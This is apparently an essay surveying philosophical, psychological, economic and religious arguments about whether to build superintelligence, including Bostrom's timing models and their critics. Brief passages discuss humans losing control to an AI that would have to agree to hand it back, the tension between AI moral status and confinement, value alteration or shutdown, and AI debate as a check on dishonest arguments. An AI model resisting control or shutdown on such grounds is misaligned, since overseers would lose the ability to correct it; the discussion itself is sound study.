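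The opposite danger, that a public vote approves superintelligence by accident, gets less attention. The public may be unable to reverse an approval, though it can reverse a refusal the next year. Suppose a country votes every year, most people are steadily opposed, and passing enthusiasm gives approval a 10 per cent chance each time. If the votes are independent, the chance of at least one approval within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A rule that one approval is enough would therefore favour building, however often people had voted no. Requiring two approvals several years apart would make such an accident much less likely, and would still let a public that had really changed its mind lift the ban.

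## What philosophers can contribute

Anyone who votes on superintelligence, or on lifting a ban on it, has to know what the term means, whether success would be worth having, and how much risk to accept in pursuing it. Philosophers have worked on all three questions, and on what people might owe to a superintelligence.

### Does "superintelligence" name one thing?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg, set a very high bar for superintelligence in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. The team also considers a bar that may be higher still, which a system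 meets if it would do no better with a large group of people helping it. They accept that a system merely as good as human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a superintelligence of a kind.

The choice would change when a ban began, as it would with the Statement's two definitions. A legislature writing a criminal law would have to choose, but Genewein and colleagues don't need to, since they treat intelligence as a continuum and want to study movement along it.

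The idea of a continuum comes from a measure by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(μ, π)

Here V is how well the agent does in an environment μ, and w is the weight given to that environment, which is greater for simpler ones. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the belief in a single scale "realism". "Pluralists" think that intelligence consists of many capacities that nobody can sensibly add up. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, so we can't say whether it navigates better than a bird without specifying the terrain.

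The weights can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 in science and 30 in persuasion, while system B scores 50 and 80. If science counts for 70 per cent of the total, A scores higher overall, by 72 to 59. If persuasion counts for 70 per cent, B scores higher, by 71 to 48.

Deciding how much weight to give each ability in a definition of intelligence means deciding what to value. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that, like health, it both describes and evaluates. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, but other definitions leave out physical tasks. So "build superintelligence" is not a goal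 until somebody decides what the system should be good at.

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to favour rules that apply to any sufficiently capable system, while pluralists prefer rules for particular uses, such as those in the EU's AI Act. Even if there is no such thing as superintelligence to ban, as a pluralist might conclude, a legislature can still name the abilities it wants to forbid, and pluralism gives it a reason to. A ban on a particular combination of abilities, such as AI research and hacking, would cover a system that surpassed everyone at both but was hopeless at comforting a child, which a ban on systems that beat people at "virtually all" tasks might miss.

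Aguirre already draws the line between Tool AI and AGI at such a combination. He would enforce the limit partly with caps on computation, which inspectors can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is. But Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow about 243 (3⁵) times as much useful work after five years. The cap would therefore have to keep falling, or inspectors would have to assess abilities directly.

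Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence excluded corporations, but Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Copies of a program can share what they learn far more directly than a corporation's employees can. A regulator who checked models one at a time could approve every copy without assessing the collective.

### Would success be good?

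Even if the technology works, nobody dies, and machines do all the useful work better than people can, there is still the question of how thriving humans would fit into such a world. Genewein and colleagues call this question "even more important and more difficult" than how AI societies would organise themselves, and leave both questions outside the scope of their report.

According to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's summary in *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom argues in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that life can remain meaningful even when nobody needs to work. Häggström suspects that most readers will react to Bostrom's scenarios with something more like "yuck". Disgust isn't an argument, but it may be a sign that the description leaves out something people value. Philosophers can go beyond counting the people who dislike such a future, as opinion polls do, and ask what exactly those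 people would miss.

Work gives people an income, something to do, and the knowledge that others need them. A government could replace the income by taxing the machines' owners. People could probably find something to do too, since they still play chess even though Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in the 1970s that people in a utopia would spend their lives playing games, which he defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

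Being needed is harder to replace. Chess players can enjoy the game just as much when a computer plays better, but a cancer researcher works to find a cure, and loses the reason for the work if a machine finds it first. It seems strange for a researcher to regret a cure because somebody else found it, but less strange to regret a whole life in which nothing one does makes a difference to strangers. People's friends and children would presumably still need them. The loss would also be uneven. Someone who cleans offices at night might miss little except the wage, and philosophers, who mostly chose their work because they like it, may overestimate what others would lose.

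Aguirre raises a different objection, that a superintelligence might treat people well but the future would belong to it and the human era would be over. This could matter even to most people, who hold no power now and would be exchanging distant human rulers for a distant machine. Human rulers grow old, depend on other people's cooperation and sometimes lose elections, while a machine that outthought everybody might do none of these things.

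Some people also want to understand the world they live in. A reader raised this in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that AI could explain things better than anyone does now, and that most devices and institutions are already black boxes to most people. This is true, but somebody understands how a telephone works, and a person who cares enough can learn, whereas nobody can promise that people will be able to understand a superintelligence's reasons.

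Losing control would be harder to reverse than losing work. As long as people still ran society, they could bring back some of the work they regretted giving up, for example by reserving certain jobs for humans. If they had handed control to an AI system, they would need its agreement to get control back. So someone who isn't worried about a life of leisure still has a reason to oppose building a system that might end up in charge, even if the system is expected to bring abundance.

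### The price of waiting

Suppose instead that success would be wonderful but might not happen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) begins by noting that 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might save many of them by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where the patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime.

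A simple version of the calculation counts only people alive now. It assumes that success would end ordinary death and that everyone faces the same yearly mortality, m. Let p₀ be the chance that building now kills everybody, and pₜ the chance after a delay of t years. If a company builds now, each person comes through with probability 1 − p₀. If it waits, each person has to survive the delay and then the launch. Waiting is better when

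(1 − m)ᵗ × (1 − pₜ) > 1 − p₀

Bostrom's daily death figure comes to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the share of people who survive a five-year delay, (1 − m)ᵗ, is 0.963. If the danger is 10 per cent now, it must fall below 1 − 0.9/0.963, or about 6.5 per cent, for the delay to be worthwhile. Roughly 300 million of today's eight billion people would die during the wait, so the delay has to remove about a third of the danger to make up for their deaths. Even a delay that removed all of the danger would be worthwhile only if it lasted no more than 14 years.

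This is already a useful result, because it turns "we need more time" into a claim that someone can check. But the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the basic case | Danger after five years must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Mortality of 2.5% a year | No level is low enough |
| One person aged 20, with mortality of 0.07% a year | 9.7% |
| Success adds 20 years of life instead of ending ordinary death | 9.7% |
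| Future people count as much in total as everyone now alive | 8.3% |
| Future people count 99 times as much | 9.97% |

The table includes a row for 2.5 per cent because Bostrom's models use that figure. He estimates that people have 40 years left on average and assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Mortality is low for most of life and rises steeply in old age, so a constant 2.5 per cent greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait.

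This matters for his conclusions. Bostrom's basic model gives the best delay as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger, m₀ is mortality now and m₁ is mortality after success, about 0.07 per cent. If the danger starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a mortality of 2.5 per cent gives "launch immediately". A mortality of 0.75 per cent gives a wait of nearly five years. For a danger of 20 per cent, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but it would still be years rather than months.

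People also face very different risks. On self-interest alone, anyone whose chance of dying is above about 2.1 per cent a year would reject a five-year delay that removed the whole 10 per cent danger. A healthy 20-year-old would accept the delay for a tiny gain in safety. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He accepts that an old person may prefer a delay for a grandchild's sake, but thinks young people's concern for their elders roughly cancels this out.

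Doubts about the benefits change the result as much as the ethics do. If the danger is 10 per cent and success adds 20 years to the 40 that people have left, building now gives each person 0.9 × 60 = 54 expected years. A five-year delay does better if the danger falls to just below 9.7 per cent. If the danger stays at 10 per cent, building is better than never building only if success adds more than four years to the average life.

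Genewein and colleagues write that even an AI far beyond human level would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and might not be able to "cure" ageing. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter, goes further and concludes that the promised benefits do not justify substantial risks. It argues partly that present systems may not lead to anything capable of scientific creativity. That argument now looks weak, since Genewein and colleagues already list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among AI's results. The chapter's stronger objection is that enthusiasts seldom explain how greater intelligence would end poverty or fix the climate, when ignorance is only part of the reason people have failed to do so.

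If future people count, extinction is much worse than just the deaths of everyone alive, and the harm from delay is relatively smaller. The last two rows of the table assume that a catastrophe would prevent all future lives and that waiting would prevent none. As the weight on future people grows, almost any reduction in danger justifies a five-year delay, but not an endless one, because a war or a pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against each other, and implies that people should wait as long as safety improves faster than the other dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

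### Bostrom's conclusions and his critics

The most quoted number in Bostrom's paper is 97 per cent, the approximate risk of death below which building superintelligence now would raise life expectancy. If success gave everybody the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 if superintelligence were never built. Building now therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97 per cent risk. This calculation compares building now only with never building, and he goes on to more complicated models.

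In Bostrom's calculation, the gain in length of life is so large that almost nothing else affects the result. By his formula, if each year after success were half as good as a year now, the highest acceptable risk would fall only to 94 per cent. A year would have to be worth about 3 per cent of what it is now before a 10 per cent risk became too high. Worries about a world without work or human leadership therefore barely change the result.

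Bostrom recognises that people may not value the thousandth year as much as the fortieth. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore tries a curve from health economics that gives extra years diminishing value, and recommends somewhat longer delays. He also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects it, citing a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Although the study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, it is weak evidence about the value of the years from 500 to 1,400.

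Bostrom's practical advice is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that researchers will learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. In one scenario the danger falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent after that. A system with an initial danger of 20 per cent should then be paused for 1.3 years. The order of the steps seems sensible, but Bostrom assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and the plan needs a developer who will actually pause. He admits that a leading company's head start is now only a few months. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes or by becoming permanent.

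Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for considering only existing people, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He writes that an ordinary person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would probably answer with an obscenity rather than 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

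Readers made similar points in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the restriction to existing people as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and wanted to see what it implied. On consent, a surgeon can set out the odds and leave the decision to the patient. These are fair replies, but the paper also states flatly that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", and a hurried minister is more likely to remember the analogy than the restriction to existing people.

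The same discussion turned to whether people care about future generations. The critic thought any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant descendants. Both can be right, since people can care a good deal about the future without weighing every possible descendant equally. In the table, even giving all future people combined the same weight as those now alive raises the threshold from 6.5 to 8.3 per cent.

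*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason for treating extinction differently from individual death that doesn't depend on concern for strangers in the far future. In its economic model, purely selfish people respond to the risk of their own death and the risk of extinction in the same way. People who care about their descendants respond differently, because their children's survival would partly make up for their own death, and extinction leaves no survivors. A calculation that treats dying of a heart attack and dying in human extinction as the same loss leaves this out.

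### What people might owe the machine

Bostrom also leaves out "digital minds with moral status", which he groups with aliens and theology as "arcane" considerations. He thinks the subject is relevant and important but hard to handle. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that someone could wrong it. Many philosophers think the capacity to suffer is enough to give a being moral status.

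The usual definitions of AGI and superintelligence don't settle whether the systems would be conscious. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that an influential DeepMind framework defines AGI by what a system can do and excludes its internal processes, including consciousness. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves consciousness open. A company could therefore build AGI or superintelligence without knowing whether it had created a conscious being. Asking the system wouldn't help much, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any.

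Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the last ten years continued for another decade, the number of AI instances that can run could grow by a factor larger than the human population. Suppose 80 billion instances were running, with a 1 per cent chance that each of them matters as much as a person. On a simple expected-value calculation, they would count for as much as 800 million people. It is reasonable to distrust this result, because it comes from multiplying a guess by a vast number. It is also unclear whether a million identical copies are a million beings or one being many times over, or whether switching off a copy with a perfect backup kills anything.

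Even so, the question affects whether to build. On the view that only existing beings count, nobody loses out if a happy machine never exists, but a suffering machine would have a complaint once it existed. That is a reason to wait even by Bostrom's restricted standard. People who think it good to create happy lives would disagree, and might see a world of contented machines as a large benefit.

Moral concern for a system can also conflict with safety. Researchers keep control of a system by confining it, testing it under false pretences, altering its values and shutting it down. If it has moral status, each of these may wrong it. People who discovered this after launch would have to choose between protecting themselves and respecting the system's interests. They can avoid that choice only by determining whether the system has moral status before launch, or by not building it.

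### Advice from people who disagree

Philosophers have argued about most of these matters for a very long time and still disagree. In Bostrom's work, the case for delay depends on whose lives count, so a government that asked him how long to wait would first have to specify that. In 2003 he argued that, if all future people count, even very long delays could be worthwhile as long as they made extinction less likely. In 2026 he counted only the living and mostly recommended short delays. The two papers don't contradict each other, and *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had already listed the point that concern for present people favours speed.

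In that book Bostrom called the situation "philosophy with a deadline". He suggested that thinkers leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors and work meanwhile on making sure that such successors exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a bolder version of this idea as an objection to its own case for preparing early. The objection is that no other preparation will matter if superintelligence goes catastrophically wrong, and that if it goes well, it can solve the remaining problems for us.

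It is reasonable to leave the foundations of mathematics to a superintelligence. That can't work for the question of whether to build one, which has to be answered first. The same goes for any question whose answer would change the decision, such as whether future people count, whether human leadership matters in itself, and whether the machines could suffer. These are some of the oldest and least settled problems on the list. The deadline is also partly a choice, since a society that found it needed more time for philosophy could delay building superintelligence.

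Disagreement between theories matters less when they recommend the same action. Suppose safety researchers could show that a five-year delay would cut the danger from 10 to 5 per cent. Waiting would then be the better choice in every row of the table except the one with the inflated mortality rate, and demographers can settle what that rate should be. Someone very old who counted only their own survival would still object. If the delay cut the danger only to 8 per cent, people who count future generations would wait, while people who count only the living and expect an end to ordinary death would build. The choice would then depend on the philosophical dispute, which further measurement of the risk could not resolve.

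In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) identify what is unusual about a world with superintelligence and derive considerations that deserve extra weight in policy, rather than giving a verdict. Officials could use these considerations without first agreeing on a complete theory of ethics, though they would still have to decide what to do when two of them conflict.

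In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) distrusts philosophers who act as public intellectuals and pronounce on everything. He works on a project that studies whether language models can support citizen participation. The philosophers on it state and defend democratic principles, then turn them into questions and indicators that other researchers can apply. This modest role is suitable because citizens have little reason to accept a philosopher's conclusion on trust when an equally able philosopher rejects it. They can, however, follow the argument themselves, which most of them can't do with a technical proof that a system is safe.

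Because philosophers disagree, they are also easy to misuse. A company that wants to build superintelligence and a campaign that wants to ban it could each find a respectable philosopher to support them. Anyone seeking advice would do better to hire several philosophers who disagree and have each state which fact or value would change their mind.

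## What sociology, psychology and other human sciences can contribute

Philosophers can work out what would be a good reason to build superintelligence. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and historians have spent decades studying whether people consider an argument, how they react to it and who benefits if it is accepted, mostly in cases that had nothing to do with AI.

### How a debate about ends became a debate about means

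In the 1960s scientists and theologians argued in public about whether human beings should redesign their own genes. By the 1980s the official discussion was mostly about which techniques were acceptable. The American sociologist John H. Evans tried to explain the change in his 2002 book *Playing God?*, which covers publications on human genetic engineering from the 1950s to 1995. Ritola's review, also titled *Playing God?*, quotes the book's central distinction between "thick" and "thin" debates. In a thick debate people argue about ends and means together, while in a thin one they take the ends as given and ask only which means serve them best.

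Evans's explanation, as Wolpe (2003) recounts it in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, is professional rivalry. Geneticists at first talked of improving humanity as a whole, which brought them into competition with theologians. The theologians' warnings alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider restricting some research. Scientists then reduced their stated aim to relieving suffering, which hardly anyone opposes, and steered the argument into government advisory commissions. The commissions had little power and preferred questions about means. They judged techniques against a short list of accepted ends: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Bioethicists took many of the seats, and their profession grew.

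The public lost its place in the debate along with the theologians. According to Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*, legislators worried that they lacked the expertise to discuss purposes, so they left the matter to commissions, which didn't discuss purposes either. *Playing God?*, the Louisville Institute's early summary of Evans's research, reports that religious arguments lost ground, and so did secular arguments of a similar form, such as the claim that an act is wrong whatever its results. At that stage, Evans thought this had happened because bioethics had come to depend on the state, instead of voluntary bodies, for money and legitimacy.

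Wolpe admires the book but thinks Evans rigged the categories. Evans doesn't count anyone who argues about ultimate ends as a bioethicist, which excludes Leon Kass, whom President Bush chose to chair his bioethics commission. The finding that bioethicists ignore ultimate ends therefore follows from Evans's definition. Wolpe also suspects that a public commission in a liberal democracy should stay away from ultimate ends, because people ought to discuss those in newspapers, in churches and around the office watercooler. That may be right for gene therapy. But if a commission on superintelligence discussed only means, and churches had no say in the outcome, the decision would be left to whoever is already building it.

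The AI debate repeats some of this. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark found that prominent statements of values for ethical AI treat the technology's arrival as settled and its ethics as a matter for experts. O'Sullivan similarly argues that making "alignment" (the effort to make AI do what people want) the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical. Anthropic asked theologians how its model should behave but not whether to build its successors. Even Sanders and Casar, who want a permanent ban, would have a board of AI experts advise the agency that enforces it.

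In other respects the AI debate has gone the opposite way from the genetics debate. Geneticists stopped talking about improving humanity when it got them into trouble, whereas the heads of AI companies still promise to transform civilisation. Some of the field's most eminent scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, are asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, and have signed the same statement as church leaders. The public debate is therefore currently quite thick, although the paid advice is thin. Evans's account suggests watching any government commission on superintelligence, particularly whether its terms of reference allow it to answer "no" to building it. Researchers could also repeat Evans's citation study on the AI literature to see whether scholars argue less about ends after companies start funding them.

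### Forecasts that help to come true

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology affect its development. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. After a company has promised a machine, its investors and engineers treat delivering it as an obligation, and rivals feel obliged to keep up. Expectations matter most before there is anything to sell. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that nobody can show the technology is useful at that stage, so continued funding depends on hope alone.

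A forecast can come true because people believe it. Suppose a technology needs $500 billion of research and investors spend $10 billion a year on it, which puts it 50 years away. A famous engineer predicts that it will arrive in ten years. Investors believe the engineer and raise their spending to $50 billion a year, and it arrives in ten years. The prediction would have been wrong if spending had stayed the same. A forecast can have this effect only if money is what's missing, so it could not produce a perpetual-motion machine, which is physically impossible.

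O'Sullivan thinks that something like this is happening with AGI and calls it "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers take jobs where the future seems to be, and governments avoid regulating their own leading companies. Other kinds of AI research are left short of people and money. Each company also justifies hurrying by pointing to less careful competitors, so the belief that someone will build AGI becomes a reason for each of them to build it.

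*The Compulsory Imaginary* compares two essays about the future of AI that company leaders wrote in the autumn of 2024, one of about a thousand words by Sam Altman and one of about ten thousand by Dario Amodei. It finds the same four rhetorical moves in both. Both writers decline the role of prophet but make predictions anyway, and both present AGI as the next stage of history. They admit real risks but fit them into a hopeful story. They also portray their companies as indispensable, though never quite as businesses. The similarity is interesting because competitors have good reasons to sound different. But the finding comes from one scholar's close reading of two texts, with no evidence about whether readers believed them.

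Some of this criticism quickly became outdated. O'Sullivan, writing in late 2025, complained that human-level AI has been "a couple of decades" away since the middle of the last century and that the date is always pushed back. But Legg hasn't changed his date since 2009, and Hassabis has brought his forward. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* contrasts AGI with narrow products such as insulin, whose failure would have been obvious, and argues that AGI's promises are set so far in an undefined future that almost nobody can check them. That was a fair description of most AGI talk for many years, but it fits poorly with a forecast for 2028 that comes with a test.

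The useful part of the sociology holds even if the forecast dates are right. If forecasts help to bring a technology about, then "it will happen anyway" is a poor excuse for the people who are making it happen. This doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible and, if anything, suggests that a society willing to spend enough might get it.

The same analysis applies to the people who warn of the danger. O'Sullivan notes that wealthy donors have paid for much of the research on extinction risk and helped place its adherents in government. He also thinks talk of catastrophe benefits the companies. That claim fits an executive who warns of disaster and keeps building, but it hardly fits campaigners who want the same executive to stop.

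### How people judge the death of everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction also prevents all future lives. He expected most people to disagree. Schubert (2018) pointed out in a talk that this expectation is a psychological hypothesis, which psychologists can test.

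In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people (members of the British and American public, and British students) to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction. But in the basic version of the question, only about a quarter thought the difference between 80 per cent and everyone dying was worse than the difference between no one and 80 per cent dying.

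The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad rose to near half when the researchers changed the victims to an animal species, had the catastrophe make everybody infertile instead of killing them, or told participants to think about the long-term consequences. It rose to roughly three-quarters when the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would go on to a utopia. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and give less thought to the future that extinction would prevent.

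The first answer need not be a mistake. In a world of eight billion people, killing 80 per cent means 6.4 billion deaths, and going from there to extinction means another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore think the first step four times as bad as the second. Bostrom adopted this restriction for his paper on timing, and many people who aren't philosophers seem to start from it too.

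A short instruction to consider the long term was enough to change many people's answers, which should worry anyone who organises a public decision. An assembly that hears about future generations on its first morning may reach a different verdict from one that doesn't, so leaving the subject out of the briefing can also influence the result. Organisers could put the question to some groups with a mention of future generations and to others without it, then publish the difference in their answers.

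The utopia result may also be awkward for the companies, because their leaders promise a marvellous future and people who believe in such a future seem to find extinction harder to accept. The study doesn't show whether this belief would make people more cautious about superintelligence, since the participants were comparing catastrophes, not deciding whether to risk one. They also all came from two rich English-speaking countries.

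People also have trouble judging large numbers. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Most people apparently pictured a single oily bird and based their answer on that. People could similarly judge superintelligence by a campaign film about one family killed by a machine, or one child cured of leukaemia.

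People also tend to judge risks and benefits together. When the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, many rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Similarly, a voter who has heard a lot about AI curing cancer might come to think AI is safer. It would help to present the evidence on risk separately and have different people describe the benefits.

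### When discussion helps

Discussion sometimes corrects errors like these, as people expect. In the 1990s the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave American students a logic puzzle in which they chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Nine per cent of the students who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of small groups. A member who sees the answer can show the others why it's right.

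Working in groups can improve people's estimates even when nobody knows the answer. In an experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires, more than 5,000 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some of them then agreed on answers in groups of five. Averaging the answers of just four groups gave a better estimate than averaging everyone's individual guesses.

Like-minded people who talk to each other often end up more extreme. In 2005 a team that included the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each from one city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups mostly moved left and the Colorado Springs groups right, and members of each group agreed with each other more than before. They had heard mainly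 arguments for the side they already favoured, and they probably wanted the others to like them.

The choice about superintelligence involves both factual questions that can be settled by demonstration and questions of value that cannot. A demographer in a discussion group could probably convince the others that the death rate in Bostrom's models is more than three times too high. Nobody can prove in the same way that human leadership matters for its own sake. On questions like that, discussion might make a group of software engineers and a group of trade unionists more certain of opposite views. Choosing members by lot, mixing them at each table and giving them balanced briefings all reduce this danger.

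Expert panels can overlook information that only one member has. In the 1980s the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave the members of each group different information about candidates in an election. The groups mostly discussed what everybody already knew and often missed the best candidate, whom they could have identified by pooling their information. A panel of nine computer scientists and one historian is likely to have the same problem and keep to computing unless the chair asks what the historian knows that the others don't.

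### The economists' statement

Economists have agreed on a short statement, "We Must Act Now", which Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints in full. It says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that "steer" it towards complementing people. Nearly 2,000 people signed within days, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Axios attributes the broad agreement to a "tight and vague" text.

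This plan gives roles to economists, officials and technology leaders, but not to workers or the general public, who would lose the jobs or enjoy the higher living standards. It mentions job losses but no danger to life, and it does not name superintelligence. It describes people steering a process already under way, and the signatories don't raise the possibility of stopping it.

That may be partly why such a wide range of people signed. Silicon Canals lists OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic among the signers, all of whom signed as individuals. Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, was on leave at Anthropic, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which announced the statement. These people would presumably have found it harder to sign a text about whether their employers should continue.

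John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Tom Cunningham, one of the four organisers, conceded that they were "driving in the fog", and Lichtenberg (2026) took the statement as an admission that the profession is flying blind. Neither Cochrane nor the statement suggests slowing down. Daron Acemoglu, a signatory, objected to the goal as well as the means in his reply, calling the current focus on AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

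Economists could say more than this about whether to build, using quite ordinary tools. Suppose a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of success, which would create $10 trillion of value, of which the company that builds it keeps $2 trillion. There is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys $200 trillion. The company can lose only what it owns, say $1 trillion. Its expected gain is then

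0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = $1.7 trillion

while for the world as a whole the result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −$11 trillion

A perfectly rational company would build superintelligence, and the world would be poorer on average. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because no court can make a company pay more than it has. Chemical plants pose the same problem, and governments often deal with it by requiring insurance or permits. An insurer couldn't cover a loss of $200 trillion, so only something like a permit or a ban would be left for superintelligence.

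### Religion and history

The Catholic Church has gone further than most religious bodies in addressing AI. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a papal letter of high teaching authority, on "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'*, report that the Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah attended the presentation. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary that shares its title with the encyclical, compares the letter with *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier document from Vatican departments. The earlier document laid the ethical groundwork, and the encyclical addresses AI with the full authority of the Church's social teaching.

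*Antiqua et Nova* applied the principle of subsidiarity to AI. Under this principle, higher authorities should leave to lower ones whatever the lower ones can manage. Although people usually invoke it against central government, the lowest body able to settle the question of superintelligence would have to be close to worldwide. A town can decide whether its schools use chatbots, but neither a town nor a country can protect itself from a superintelligence built abroad. Someone who takes subsidiarity seriously could therefore support an international prohibition, and would struggle to defend leaving the choice to a company. People who aren't Catholic can also use this argument, since the European Union's treaties contain the same principle.

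Scholars of religion also study prophecy as a kind of story. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares talk of an AI apocalypse with millenarian movements, which expect an upheaval to replace a corrupt present with a perfect age. The resemblance may help explain why some people find the prediction gripping. It doesn't show whether the prediction is true, because an asteroid would be just as dangerous if the astronomers who spotted it spoke in religious terms.

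History can help more directly, by showing who gained from earlier technologies and when. The economists compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, and the economic historian Robert Allen has estimated who gained from that revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by about 46 per cent and real wages by about 12 per cent. Many people worked their whole lives in that period and saw little of the new wealth, although their great-grandchildren benefited from it. Historians dispute the wage figures, and the lag might be shorter in a faster revolution. But anyone who accepts a risk in exchange for a share of the benefits should ask when that share will arrive and who will still be alive to receive it.

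New technology can also change what people want. *Beyond Regulation*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, uses the example of railways, which largely created the wish to travel fast. Air travel and email then looked like better ways of getting what everybody already wanted. This complicates Hassabis's expectation that people will accept AI once it has cured diseases. They may well come to approve, but AI would have partly shaped their approval, so it wouldn't show that people who had refused beforehand were wrong. Those who refuse also have preferences shaped by the technologies they grew up with.

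### Helping to decide and helping to build

Much social science about AI is for people who have already decided to build it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, makes the best-known case for this kind of research. Companies train AI partly on people's judgments, and people are biased, inconsistent and easy to mislead. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Debate works only if honest arguments are easier to defend to a human judge than dishonest ones, which depends on human psychology as much as on computers. AI systems could not debate well in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments, designed with social scientists, in which people would play the debaters as well as the judge.

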